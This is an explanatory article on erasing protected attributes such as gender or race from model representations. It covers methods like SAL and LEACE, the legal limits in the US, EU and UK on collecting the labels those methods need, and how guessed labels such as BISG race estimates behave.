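# Keeping a model from knowing something when the labels cannot be collected

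## What it means for a model not to know something

Developers sometimes want a machine-learning model to work without a particular piece of information. An employer may want software to sort job applicants without using their gender. A hospital that shares X-ray data may want to hide which patients have had which treatments, and an AI company may want a chatbot that can teach biology but cannot help anyone build a weapon. Researchers call the unwanted information the guarded attribute, and removing it from a model's internals concept erasure. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) traces the field to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who in 2016 tried to remove gender from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software.

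Most methods since then have needed labels, which record the true value of the guarded attribute for each example. Labels can be scarce or private, and sometimes the law forbids collecting them. A case with plentiful labels makes it easiest to see what a developer loses without them.

### Biographies without names or pronouns

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) has become a standard example. The researchers gathered 397,340 short biographies from an archive of web pages and trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person had, using everything after the opening sentence. They took a gender label for every person from the pronouns in the biography.

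A recruiter might use such a tool to search the web for surgeons, where its mistakes would matter. The simplest classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. This difference is called the true-positive-rate gap, the difference between two groups in how often a classifier correctly recognises members of a class. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier found.

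Deleting explicit gender words from a biography leaves other clues to gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed each subject's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs", then trained a separate classifier to guess gender from what remained. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation gave no clue and chance was 50%. A classifier that looked only at which words occurred reached 65.5% accuracy, and a neural network reached 68.2%. The words that helped the network most were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", but so many words correlate with gender that deleting them all would leave little of the biography. The deletions narrowed the occupation classifier's true-positive-rate gaps between men and women with almost no loss of accuracy, but the gap stayed very large for some occupations.

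This shows that the text still contains information about gender, but not that the occupation classifier picks it up. Checking that requires looking inside the model, which encodes each input as a list of numbers called its representation. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, uses 768 numbers. A probe is a separate classifier trained to predict the guarded attribute from the representation, and leakage is the extent to which the probe beats chance.

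*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) reports this test on Twitter messages. Elazar and Goldberg trained one network to predict a message's sentiment and another to predict whether it mentioned another user. Neither network received the race of a message's author, and race had no statistical relation to either task in the training data. Probes still recovered race 64.5% of the time from the sentiment network and 71.5% of the time from the mention network, where chance is 50%. When they skewed the data so that sentiment and race were correlated, the figure for the sentiment network rose to 73.5%.

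Deleting an attribute from the input does not remove it from the model, because the remaining words still partly determine it. Ordinary training does nothing to stop a network from encoding the attribute when it is useless for the task, and encourages the network to encode it when it is useful.

### Three constraints

"The model does not know the applicant's gender" can mean quite different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

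In one sense, a model does not know an attribute if no probe can recover it from the model's internal representation. We call this the readout constraint. Its strength depends on which probes it covers, because a more flexible probe may recover an attribute that no simple probe can.

The parity constraint requires that the model's outputs, or its errors, do not differ by group. Equal outputs would mean predicting "surgeon" for the same share of men and women. Equal errors would mean, among other things, no gap in true-positive rate between men and women.

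For weapons, the knowledge constraint requires that the model be unable to provide hazardous knowledge, however cleverly somebody asks. The model may still recognize that a question is about nerve agents, as long as it cannot answer it.

A model can meet one of these criteria without meeting another. A classifier that made no mistakes would have no true-positive-rate gap, whatever its representation contained. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their network, which still gave weight to the word "women" for occupations with little or no gap.

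Conversely, any useful classifier that works from a representation with no trace of the group must make unequal errors across groups, as long as class and group are correlated in the data. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B belong to some class. Because the representation has no trace of the group, the classifier must pick the same share of both groups. Let *t* be the rate at which it picks true members of the class and *f* the rate at which it picks non-members, and suppose both rates are the same in each group. It then picks a share 0.8*t* + 0.2*f* of group A and 0.2*t* + 0.8*f* of group B. Those shares are equal only if *t* = *f*, which means the classifier picks members no more often than non-members and is useless.

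He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general form of this and show its effect on chest X-ray classifiers. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the guarded attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a sign that the patient has had treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without one. The researchers scored their classifiers by AUROC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Before erasure, a linear classifier's AUROC was 0.063 higher on treated cases than on untreated ones. Linear erasure of the tube attribute reversed this gap and roughly tripled it, leaving the AUROC 0.194 lower on treated cases.

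The knowledge constraint differs from both of the others. A model may recognise the topic of a dangerous question from its wording, so that a probe can easily detect the topic, and still be unable to give a useful answer. A model that gives every user the same weapon recipe satisfies parity perfectly but violates the knowledge constraint.

### Erasure with labels, on four points

Most erasure research targets the readout constraint. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced a simple method for this, spectral attribute removal (SAL), which finds the directions in which representations vary together with the label and removes them.

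Write **x** for a representation and *z* for its label, both shifted so that their averages are zero. SAL computes the cross-covariance of the two over all *n* examples,

Ω = (1/*n*) Σ **x**ᵢ*z*ᵢ

and then applies singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into perpendicular directions ranked by strength. Engineers normally use the decomposition to keep the strongest directions. SAL discards the strongest *k* and projects every representation onto the rest.

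Four points are enough to see it work. Put (2, 1) and (2, −1) in one group, with label +1, and (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) in the other, with label −1. Multiplying each point by its label and averaging gives

Ω = ¼ [(2, 1) + (2, −1) − (−2, 1) − (−2, −1)] = (2, 0).

All the covariance lies along the horizontal axis, so that is the direction to remove. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves the points (0, 1) and (0, −1) in both groups. No probe of any kind can now separate the groups, and whatever the second coordinate encoded is intact.

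Removing one direction from a real representation may not remove the information. A linear probe could predict gender perfectly from one set of word embeddings. Removing one direction made no difference, and removing two lowered the probe's accuracy to 50.2%. On BERT representations of the biographies, removing two directions cut the typical true-positive-rate gap across occupations from 0.21 to 0.09 and lowered occupation accuracy from 80% to 78%.

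In the worked example Ω is also half the difference between the two groups' average positions, which reflects a general link between covariance and group averages. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that three conditions are equivalent: the groups have the same average representation; the representation has zero covariance with the label; and no linear predictor achieves a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex measure of loss (the kind that ordinary linear probes minimise). Its method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), meets these conditions with the smallest possible average change to the representations. It rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance, projects out the directions that covary with the label, and undoes the rescaling. On the four points above, LEACE does the same thing as SAL, but when the coordinates correlate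 with one another, SAL changes the representations more than necessary.

Belrose and colleagues used two linear erasure methods, LEACE and SAL, to remove part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. The model's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte under LEACE and to 3.24 under SAL, which is worse than predicting each word fragment from its frequency alone. Erasing random directions instead left the error unchanged. Linear erasure can therefore change what a network does as well as what a probe detects. But every sentence contains parts of speech, and a hazardous topic is a far narrower target. The same researchers called for experiments on narrower concepts with behavioural measures, and until someone runs them we can infer little from this result about the knowledge constraint.

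LEACE does not ensure parity either. On the biographies, the typical true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure. When the researchers refitted the occupation classifier to the erased representations, its accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, to 78.1%, and the gap went back up to 0.158.

### Where linear erasure stops

Now take four different points: (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one group, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the other. The cross-covariance is

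Ω = ¼ [(1, 1) + (−1, −1) − (1, −1) − (−1, 1)] = (0, 0).

Both groups already have their average at the origin, so SAL finds no direction to remove and LEACE leaves the points where they are. A linear probe fitted in the usual way learns to output a constant. But a probe that can multiply the two coordinates separates the groups perfectly, because their product is 1 for every member of the first group and −1 for every member of the second.

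Trained networks contain a lot of structure like this. Shao and colleagues removed 30 directions from word embeddings, and nonlinear probes could still predict gender. He and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of celebrity photographs from four image models, across 85 pairs of task and guarded attribute. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe scored an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as it mathematically must. On new photographs, a linear probe scored between 0.538 and 0.554, and a small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

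A natural repair is to add the product of its coordinates to each representation. This extra entry covaries with the label, so SAL can remove it. Shao and colleagues built a version of this using kernels, which are functions that compare examples on many such derived features without computing each one. It worked well against probes of the matching type. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this is still linear erasure in a larger space, so a probe that is nonlinear in that space can still recover the label. When they tested earlier nonlinear methods on BERT models trained further for the task, the best left gender or race predictable at 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on all three of their benchmarks.

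Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to make the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages. In the second example, keeping only the first coordinate achieves this, because each group then has one point at 1 and one at −1, and no probe can tell the groups apart. This solution can be found by comparing the two distributions directly, but not from covariance. Saillenfest and Lemberger's LEOPARD (*Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, 2025) searches for such projections. Akbari and colleagues' Obliviator reshapes the representation in many small steps, each of which lowers a measure of statistical dependence on the attribute. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to produce a representation independent of the attribute, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that representation plus the attribute. If the decoder succeeds,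 the encoder has removed only information about the attribute.

The table gives results for BERT representations of the biographies. Always guessing the more common gender scores about 53.5%. The Obliviator figures come from Simai and colleagues.

| Method | Gender accuracy of a nonlinear probe | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure (Saillenfest and Lemberger) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
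| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |

That is fast progress, but the scores come from particular trained probes and don't prove that every other probe would fail. Simai and colleagues do prove that their method erases the attribute perfectly if the decoder is perfect and the representation is truly independent of the attribute, but training on finite data guarantees neither. Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that blocking every nonlinear probe without wrecking the representation is computationally intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose, and the results in the table don't refute this. They noted that, in the worst case, the attribute could be hidden in the numbers as if encrypted.

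*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* shows that a perfectly erased representation can retain at most the information left in the original once the group is known. Four equally likely points carry two bits, and the group accounts for one, so at most one bit can survive. The erasures in both worked examples reach that limit. The proof assumes a finite set of possible representations and no overlap between the groups. The limit applies to total information, and accuracy on a particular task may fall much less. When Akbari and colleagues used occupation labels to guide erasure on representations from DeepSeek, a much larger language model than BERT, they removed gender fully with only a mild loss of occupation accuracy. They concluded that much of the usual loss comes from how a given model entangles gender with occupation, rather than from how the two are related in the world.

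### Where labels enter

The most obvious use of labels is to fit the eraser. Computing Ω requires multiplying each representation by its label, and the nonlinear methods need to know the groups just as much. Shao and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on 100,000 Twitter messages in which race and sentiment were strongly correlated, but gave SAL race labels for only 5,000 of them. The true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.40 to 0.17, about as far as with the full set of labels, and accuracy fell by one point. A linear eraser may need only a few thousand trustworthy labels, which is why so much effort has gone into finding substitutes for them.

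Tuning also uses labels, though less visibly. The developer must decide how many directions SAL removes or how many dimensions LEOPARD keeps. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest setting a ceiling on a measure such as the accuracy of a gender probe, and keeping as many dimensions as that ceiling allows. Akbari and colleagues run their procedure until their probes perform close to chance. Both approaches use the labels at every setting the developer tries.

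Checking whether a model knows something requires labels that were not used for fitting or tuning. A linear probe scoring at chance on the data used to fit LEACE is no evidence that the model lacks the information, because the method forces that result. Elazar and Goldberg found a less obvious problem in adversarial training, in which a network learns its task while also learning to defeat a built-in probe. The built-in probe ended at 49%, which looked like a complete success, but a fresh probe of the same design, trained afterwards on the same messages, reached 56% on those messages and 59.7% on new ones.

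Even a newly trained probe on new data can mislead if it is evaluated only on the population as a whole. In the chest X-rays, a probe for the tube scored 0.804 after LEACE. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone could have scored 0.886, so the erased representation seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. He et al. then tested patients with and without a collapsed lung separately, and a probe still detected the tube within those groups with an AUROC of 0.771. This check required both the diagnosis and the guarded attribute for every image, and enough images of each combination. The rarest combination, a tube without a collapsed lung, appeared in 34 of the roughly 3,850 images in each test set.

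## Why the labels are missing: law, privacy and secrecy

A few thousand trustworthy labels may be enough to fit an eraser, but many developers cannot get even those. Sometimes the law forbids asking for them, or allows asking but restricts how the answers may be used. In other cases the material is secret or illegal to possess, or people decline to give the information. The reason the labels are missing determines what a developer can use instead. A lender that may not ask about race can still guess it from customers' surnames and addresses, but a developer has no comparable substitute for photographs that are illegal to own.

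### Lenders that may not ask

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in American lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, implements it through Regulation B, which generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex (CFPB, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). Not knowing an applicant's race makes it harder for a loan officer to discriminate. But a model can pick up race from other details in the application, as Elazar and Goldberg's networks did from the wording of Twitter messages, and the lender then has no labels to check whether this has happened.

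One exception lets a lender ask for this information to run a self-test, which is a check on its own compliance with the act. The lender must tell applicants that they need not answer, that it is monitoring its compliance, and that the law forbids it to discriminate based on an answer or a refusal. It must also disclose any plan to fill in missing answers using an applicant's appearance or surname. The regulation therefore allows for a proxy label, which is a guess at the missing label from other data. Lenders may also collect the information under a court order or an agreement with an enforcement agency.

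For loans secured on the applicant's home, the lender must instead request the information for monitoring, and a separate regulation generally requires lenders to report the race, ethnicity and sex of applicants for certain home loans. A bank must therefore ask about a customer's race when she applies for a mortgage, but generally may not ask when she applies for a car loan. This makes mortgage records one of the few places where anyone can compare guesses about borrowers' race with the borrowers' own answers.

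### What the CFPB changed

When the CFPB rewrote other parts of Regulation B, it kept the ban on asking but removed the "effects test", one of the main reasons for wanting labels. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful without any intent to discriminate if it disproportionately harmed one group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way. A lender could check for this only by comparing groups.

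The CFPB proposed abolishing the test in November 2025 and issued the final rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. According to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the act does not recognise liability for unequal effects alone. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that borrowers can still bring such claims over home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and that some state laws may allow them for other credit. Lenders therefore still have a reason to measure unequal effects in home loans, where they have the labels, and may have one in some states for car loans and credit cards, where they mostly do not.

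Another CFPB rule, issued on 1 May 2026, cut back the collection of data on small-business lending. Lenders that remain covered still record the race and sex of a firm's principal owners, but the rule dropped the data on prices and reasons for denial. The race and sex labels will be less useful because they are harder to connect to how lenders treated applicants.

The April rule may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit on 29 October, in which NCLC represents the plaintiffs. However the courts rule, lenders would not gain a general right to ask about race.

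### Europe's exception for finding bias

European law has a wider prohibition. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids collecting, storing, analysing or otherwise processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an annotated copy of one article of the EU's AI Act, lists the categories as race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, health, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European employer could check a hiring model for a gap between men and women without an Article 9 exception, though the GDPR's ordinary rules would still apply. Checking for a gap between ethnic groups is much harder because data on ethnicity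 does require an exception.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, process special-category data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that provision with a broader permission in a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The change came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

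The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and up-to-date security and privacy measures protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
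- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The first condition legally requires a developer to rule out substitutes for the labels before it processes real ones. This is slightly circular, because the most direct way to show that synthetic data gives the wrong answer is to compare it with true labels, which the developer may not process until it has shown this. In practice it would probably have to rely on other people's published comparisons. The conditions on access and deletion also make checking harder. Read literally, the access condition stops a company from giving its labels to an outside auditor, and the deletion condition leaves it with no labels to test against if the model changes a year later.

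For now, the law allows this but mostly does not require it. The Omnibus postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, including the requirement to examine training data for bias, until 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit tools and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For everyone else, Article 4a expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

Article 9 itself may also change, because a separate proposal, the "data omnibus", would amend the GDPR. EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to *Digitaler Omnibus* (Rudl, 2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

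### Four kinds of ban

A statement such as "the company cannot use race" can refer to several different restrictions. A law might forbid collecting a label, inferring it, using it to train a model, or using it in a decision about a person, and each ban rules out different methods.

A law against using group labels in decisions does little to hinder erasure. A developer needs labels to fit LEACE, but it then applies the same transformation to every new applicant, so their labels aren't needed. If the law forbids collecting labels but not inferring them, the developer can use proxy labels. If it forbids both, the developer needs a method that works without a label for each person. If it allows labels for testing but not for training, the developer can use them to measure a problem but not to fix it.

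American credit law closely regulates asking applicants about protected traits but barely regulates inferring them. Section 1002.5 bans inquiries, and guessing race from a surname already on file is not an inquiry. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5* even acknowledges that a permitted question may disclose marital status. For example, a lender may ask about alimony payments, although the answer can reveal a divorce. However, even after the April 2026 rule, a lender discriminates if it deliberately uses a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race to favour or disfavour a group. A lender may therefore guess race to audit its loans, but it gets into legal trouble if it uses the guess to decide who receives one.

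Section 1002.5 does not settle whether a lender may use applicants' answers to a self-test question to train an eraser. Applicants give those answers after the lender has told them that it is monitoring its compliance. Article 4a is clearer because it covers correcting bias as well as detecting it.

In Europe, an inferred label can itself be regulated data. The GDPR's ban covers data "revealing" ethnic origin and several other characteristics, and the EU's Court of Justice has read this broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner counted as processing special-category data, because the name could indirectly disclose the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A surname in a customer file probably isn't ethnic data on its own, but if a company calculates ethnicity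 scores from surnames, it is very hard to argue that the scores aren't, even if many are wrong. The company would need an exception for the scores much as it would for people's own answers, so proxy labels are far less useful for avoiding the legal restrictions than they are in the United States.

| Act | US lender, race, car loan | EU developer, ethnic origin |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Banned, with exceptions such as self-tests | Banned unless an exception applies |
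| Inferring | Not covered by § 1002.5 | Probably treated like asking |
| Training a model | Not settled by § 1002.5 | Allowed for correcting bias, under Article 4a's conditions |
| Deciding about a person | Banned as discrimination | Outside Article 4a's permission |

### Images that nobody may hold

Child sexual abuse images are themselves illegal, unlike a text or application form that is missing only a race label. British law forbids making, possessing or distributing them, including AI-generated ones. A developer that wants an image model to be incapable of producing them therefore cannot collect examples to train a filter. It also cannot test the model by asking for one, because the model might produce an illegal image. According to Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*, criminal liability prevented developers from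 carrying out safety testing for this material.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets a minister permit chosen organisations to test what models are capable of. The government's factsheet on abuse material, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), calls this a "technology testing defence". The press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of possible testers. Before any company can rely on the defence, the minister must make regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. The same clauses cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, as the responsible minister explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government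 amendments* (Hanson, 2025).

This power is for testing, so a company that wanted a labelled collection of abuse images to fit an eraser would need some other authority. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making or possessing a model adapted to generate such images, but the official text still marked that offence as not in force in August 2026.

The Digital Omnibus amended the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems that generate abuse material. The ban covers systems built for other purposes if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A recital, an explanatory note at the start of the regulation, says this should not prevent testers from using a system to check compliance where national law gives them a defence. Developers' freedom to test therefore still depends on which country they are in.

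One substitute is to let an authorised body hold the examples and allow others to check files against them. British police keep a database of millions of known abuse files, and border officers can scan a phone against it in about 15 seconds without seeing any image. But the scan recognises only files already in the database, so it would miss the new pictures that an image generator produces.

### When the label is the secret

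Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment anyone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. So a private AI company cannot collect classified documents and harmless ones to train a model to tell them apart.

Labelling public documents can also reveal secrets. If an official with a security clearance marked which of a hundred bomb designs from the internet would work, the marks would disclose the secret even though every design was already public. Either the labelling must stay inside the government, or officials must describe the dangerous topics without handing over real examples. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration did something like the second in 2025, when they built a classifier for nuclear questions with the help of generated prompts.

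### Ordinary gaps

Labels are often missing because people just do not answer, rather than because of a law or a secret. Refusals would do little harm if they were random, since the smaller sample would still resemble the whole. But suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from some group, and 80% of the approved applicants gave their race but only 30% of the rejected ones did. For every 100 applicants, the labelled records then contain 48 approvals and 12 rejections, so the approval rate appears to be 80%, which is 20 percentage points too high even though every label is correct.

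Labels can also be missing for administrative reasons. A mortgage lender that no longer meets the reporting criteria does not have to keep collecting race data, though Regulation B allows it to if it reported in any of the previous five years. A researcher who combines several lenders' files may therefore find labels in only some of them.

People also disagree about what some of the categories should be. De-Arteaga and colleagues took gender from the pronouns in a biography, which show how the writer referred to someone and may not match how that person would answer. The CFPB's May 2026 rule stopped lenders from using detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity in small-business data. A single label for all Asian owners makes it impossible to see whether lenders treat Vietnamese and Indian owners differently. Better proxies cannot settle what the categories should be, because a proxy needs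 an agreed true value to approximate.

Cost is the easiest cause to work around. Someone has to look at each chest X-ray to see whether it shows a tube, and it takes an expert's time to judge whether a passage of biology would help someone make a weapon. But a developer with a small budget can still pay for a few hundred careful labels and try to get as much use from them as possible, unlike a developer that isn't allowed to collect any.

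## Guessing the missing label from other data

A lender that is not allowed to ask about race can still estimate it from customers' names and addresses. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses both to calculate the probability that a person belongs to each race, based on American census figures for the racial make-up of people with each common surname and for where people of each race live. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers in health, finance and politics have long guessed race in similar ways. Technology companies do too. Meta, for example, has measured racial fairness with a model that predicts race from a zip code.

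### One customer, step by step

Write *s* for a customer's surname, *g* for her neighbourhood and *r* for a race. BISG computes

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r*′ | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*′)

P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with her surname who belong to race *r*. P(*g* | *r*) is the share of all people of that race who live in her neighbourhood. The denominator sums over every race so that the probabilities add up to one.

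Here is the calculation for one customer, with invented figures.

| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with her surname | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Residents of her neighbourhood per 100,000 people of that race nationally | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Product | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability (product divided by 13) | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Her surname alone would leave the lender with an even chance that she is Black. Her address raises it to 77%.

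The formula is Bayes's rule plus the assumption that, among people of the same race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. Marriage can violate this assumption. A white woman who took the surname Chen from her husband is more likely than other white women to live in a neighbourhood with many Chinese families. BISG does not account for this, so it tends to underestimate the chance that she is white.

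The lender can use the 77% as it stands, or it can assign each customer to her most probable group. Assigning customers this way is called thresholding, and it discards the difference between a customer at 51% and one at 99%.

### Where the guess enters training

Suppose the lender wants a model that approves two groups at equal rates. It can add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

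error + λ × (gap in approval rates between the proxy groups)

A larger λ reduces the gap but leads to more mistakes. Another option is to look for the most accurate model whose proxy gap stays below some tolerance, such as 0.03. The proxy labels can also replace the true ones in an erasure method such as spectral attribute removal (SAL).

All three use the guesses only during training. The finished model evaluates a new applicant without guessing her race, so the lender avoids the legal trouble of basing loan decisions on a guess.

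### When a weak proxy is enough

A proxy that is often wrong can still work well if, within each true group, its errors are unrelated to the quantity being studied. This assumption is called conditional independence. For loan approvals, it means that the members of group A whom the proxy misclassifies have the same approval rate as those it classifies correctly, and likewise for group B.

Let *R*ᴀ and *R*ʙ be the true approval rates. Let *u* be the share of people in proxy group A who really belong to B, and *v* the share of people in proxy group B who really belong to A. Each proxy group is then a mixture of the two true groups:

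rate in proxy group A = (1 − *u*)*R*ᴀ + *uR*ʙ

rate in proxy group B = *vR*ᴀ + (1 − *v*)*R*ʙ

Subtracting gives

proxy gap = (1 − *u* − *v*) × (*R*ᴀ − *R*ʙ)

If *u* and *v* are both 0.2, a true gap of 0.05 appears as a proxy gap of 0.03. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error is at most the true gap multiplied by *u* + *v*, or 0.02 here. They advise trusting an unadjusted proxy only when it is accurate and the true gap is small. They report that on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, models with a gap of about 0.02 when race was guessed from surnames had a true gap above 0.10.

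Even a weak proxy can be used in training, because the equation implies that when the proxy gap is zero, the true gap is also zero, unless *u* + *v* is exactly 1. A developer that can tolerate a true gap of 0.05 has to set the tolerance for the proxy gap at 0.03. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues prove this in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) for noise that mixes the two groups in this way, and show that existing methods for estimating error rates in noisy labels can be used to set this tolerance.

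When one group is small, the rates *u* and *v* can be much worse than a proxy's overall accuracy suggests. Suppose group A is 10% of the population and the proxy is right about 95% of people in each group. Out of every 1,000 people, it correctly assigns 95 members of A to A but also assigns 45 of the 900 members of B to A. Almost a third of proxy group A is wrong, and a true gap of 0.05 appears as 0.034.

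Erasure has a similar property. Code the true label *z* as +1 or −1, and suppose the proxy flips a share *a* of the +1 labels and a share *b* of the −1 labels, regardless of the input. (These are shares of the true groups, whereas *u* and *v* were shares of the proxy groups.) The average proxy label is 1 − 2*a* for people whose true label is +1, and 2*b* − 1 for people whose true label is −1. One formula covers both cases:

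average proxy label = (*b* − *a*) + (1 − *a* − *b*)*z*

The constant *b* − *a* does not change a covariance, so the cross-covariance of the representations with the proxy is (1 − *a* − *b*)Ω, where Ω is the cross-covariance with the true label. This vector is shorter than Ω but points along the same line. In the earlier example with points at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), Ω was (2, 0). Flipping 20% of the labels in each group changes the cross-covariance to (1.2, 0), so SAL still removes the horizontal axis. LEACE also depends only on the direction, so it makes the same change as with perfect labels.

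The result holds for averages over a large population. In a finite sample, the signal shrinks while the random scatter stays about the same size, so a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − *a* − *b*)² times as many examples to estimate the direction equally precisely. With 20% flips, that is 2.8 times as many. Shao and colleagues got most of the benefit of SAL from 5,000 true labels, so about 14,000 proxy labels of this quality should work as well. A lender with a million customers has more than enough data for this.

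### When the errors follow the content

Assuming that labels flip independently is reasonable for random clerical errors, but not for labels guessed from surnames. A Black customer in a mostly white suburb is especially likely to be mislabelled by BISG, and she may also be richer than the Black customers it labels correctly. Her income affects both her application and her chance of approval, so the proxy's errors are related to what the developer is trying to equalise.

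The same four points show what this does to erasure. Suppose the proxy is always right at (2, 1) and (−2, −1), but gets half the people at (2, −1) and half the people at (−2, 1) wrong. A quarter of all labels are wrong. The average proxy labels at the two unreliable points are zero, so those points drop out and

cross-covariance = ¼ [(2, 1) − (−2, −1)] = (1, 0.5)

SAL now removes a tilted direction. Members of one true group end up at either 0 or −1.8 on the remaining line, and members of the other at either 0 or +1.8, so a simple probe can recover the group 75% of the time. If the same number of errors had been random, SAL would have removed the horizontal axis and the probe would have done no better than chance.

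Constraints on approval rates can fail just as badly. Suppose there are four equally common types of applicant, whose probabilities of belonging to a group are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Thresholding puts the first two types in the group and the other two outside it. If a model approves everyone of the first and third types and nobody else, the approval rate under these guessed labels is 50% both inside and outside the group, but the true rates are 65% for members and 35% for everyone else.

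| Probability of membership | Proxy group | Decision | Members approved | Non-members approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | In | Approve | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | In | Reject | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Out | Approve | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | Out | Reject | 0 | 0 |

Each proxy group has an approval rate of 50%, so the model satisfies the constraint exactly. But the membership probabilities add up to 2, and the approved types contribute 1.3 of that, so 65% of true members get a loan. For non-members, the same calculation gives 0.7 out of 2, or 35%.

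A quarter of each proxy group belongs to the other group, so the scaling rule would predict a proxy gap of 15 percentage points, half the true gap. The rule fails because conditional independence does not hold, since the model approves 60% of the members whom the proxy classifies correctly and 80% of those it misclassifies. Using the probabilities as weights, without thresholding, would reveal the gap in this example, because the applicant's type determines the decision and the probabilities are correct for each type. BISG probabilities do not guarantee this, because a lender's decision depends on much more than surname and address.

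In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove by counterexample that a model's predictions can be independent of the most probable group without being independent of the true group. They describe the result as folklore for which they could find no precise reference. In their counterexample, inputs run from 0 to 1, and the proxy splits people into two groups at 0.5. The model adds 0.3 to inputs in the lower group and subtracts 0.2 from those in the upper group, so scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8. Even so, 40% of one true group and 60% of the other score below 0.55.

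They also prove that the opposite order can fail. A developer might use true labels to train a model that treats the true groups equally, then give it guessed labels once it is in use. In their example, this leaves 25% of one group and 50% of the other in the top range of scores. On real data about violent crime in 1,994 American communities, the same approach gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and equality than an earlier method that does not assign people to guessed groups. Their own method uses the estimated probability of group membership directly, and it matched or beat the alternatives they tested.

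### How proxies have done in practice

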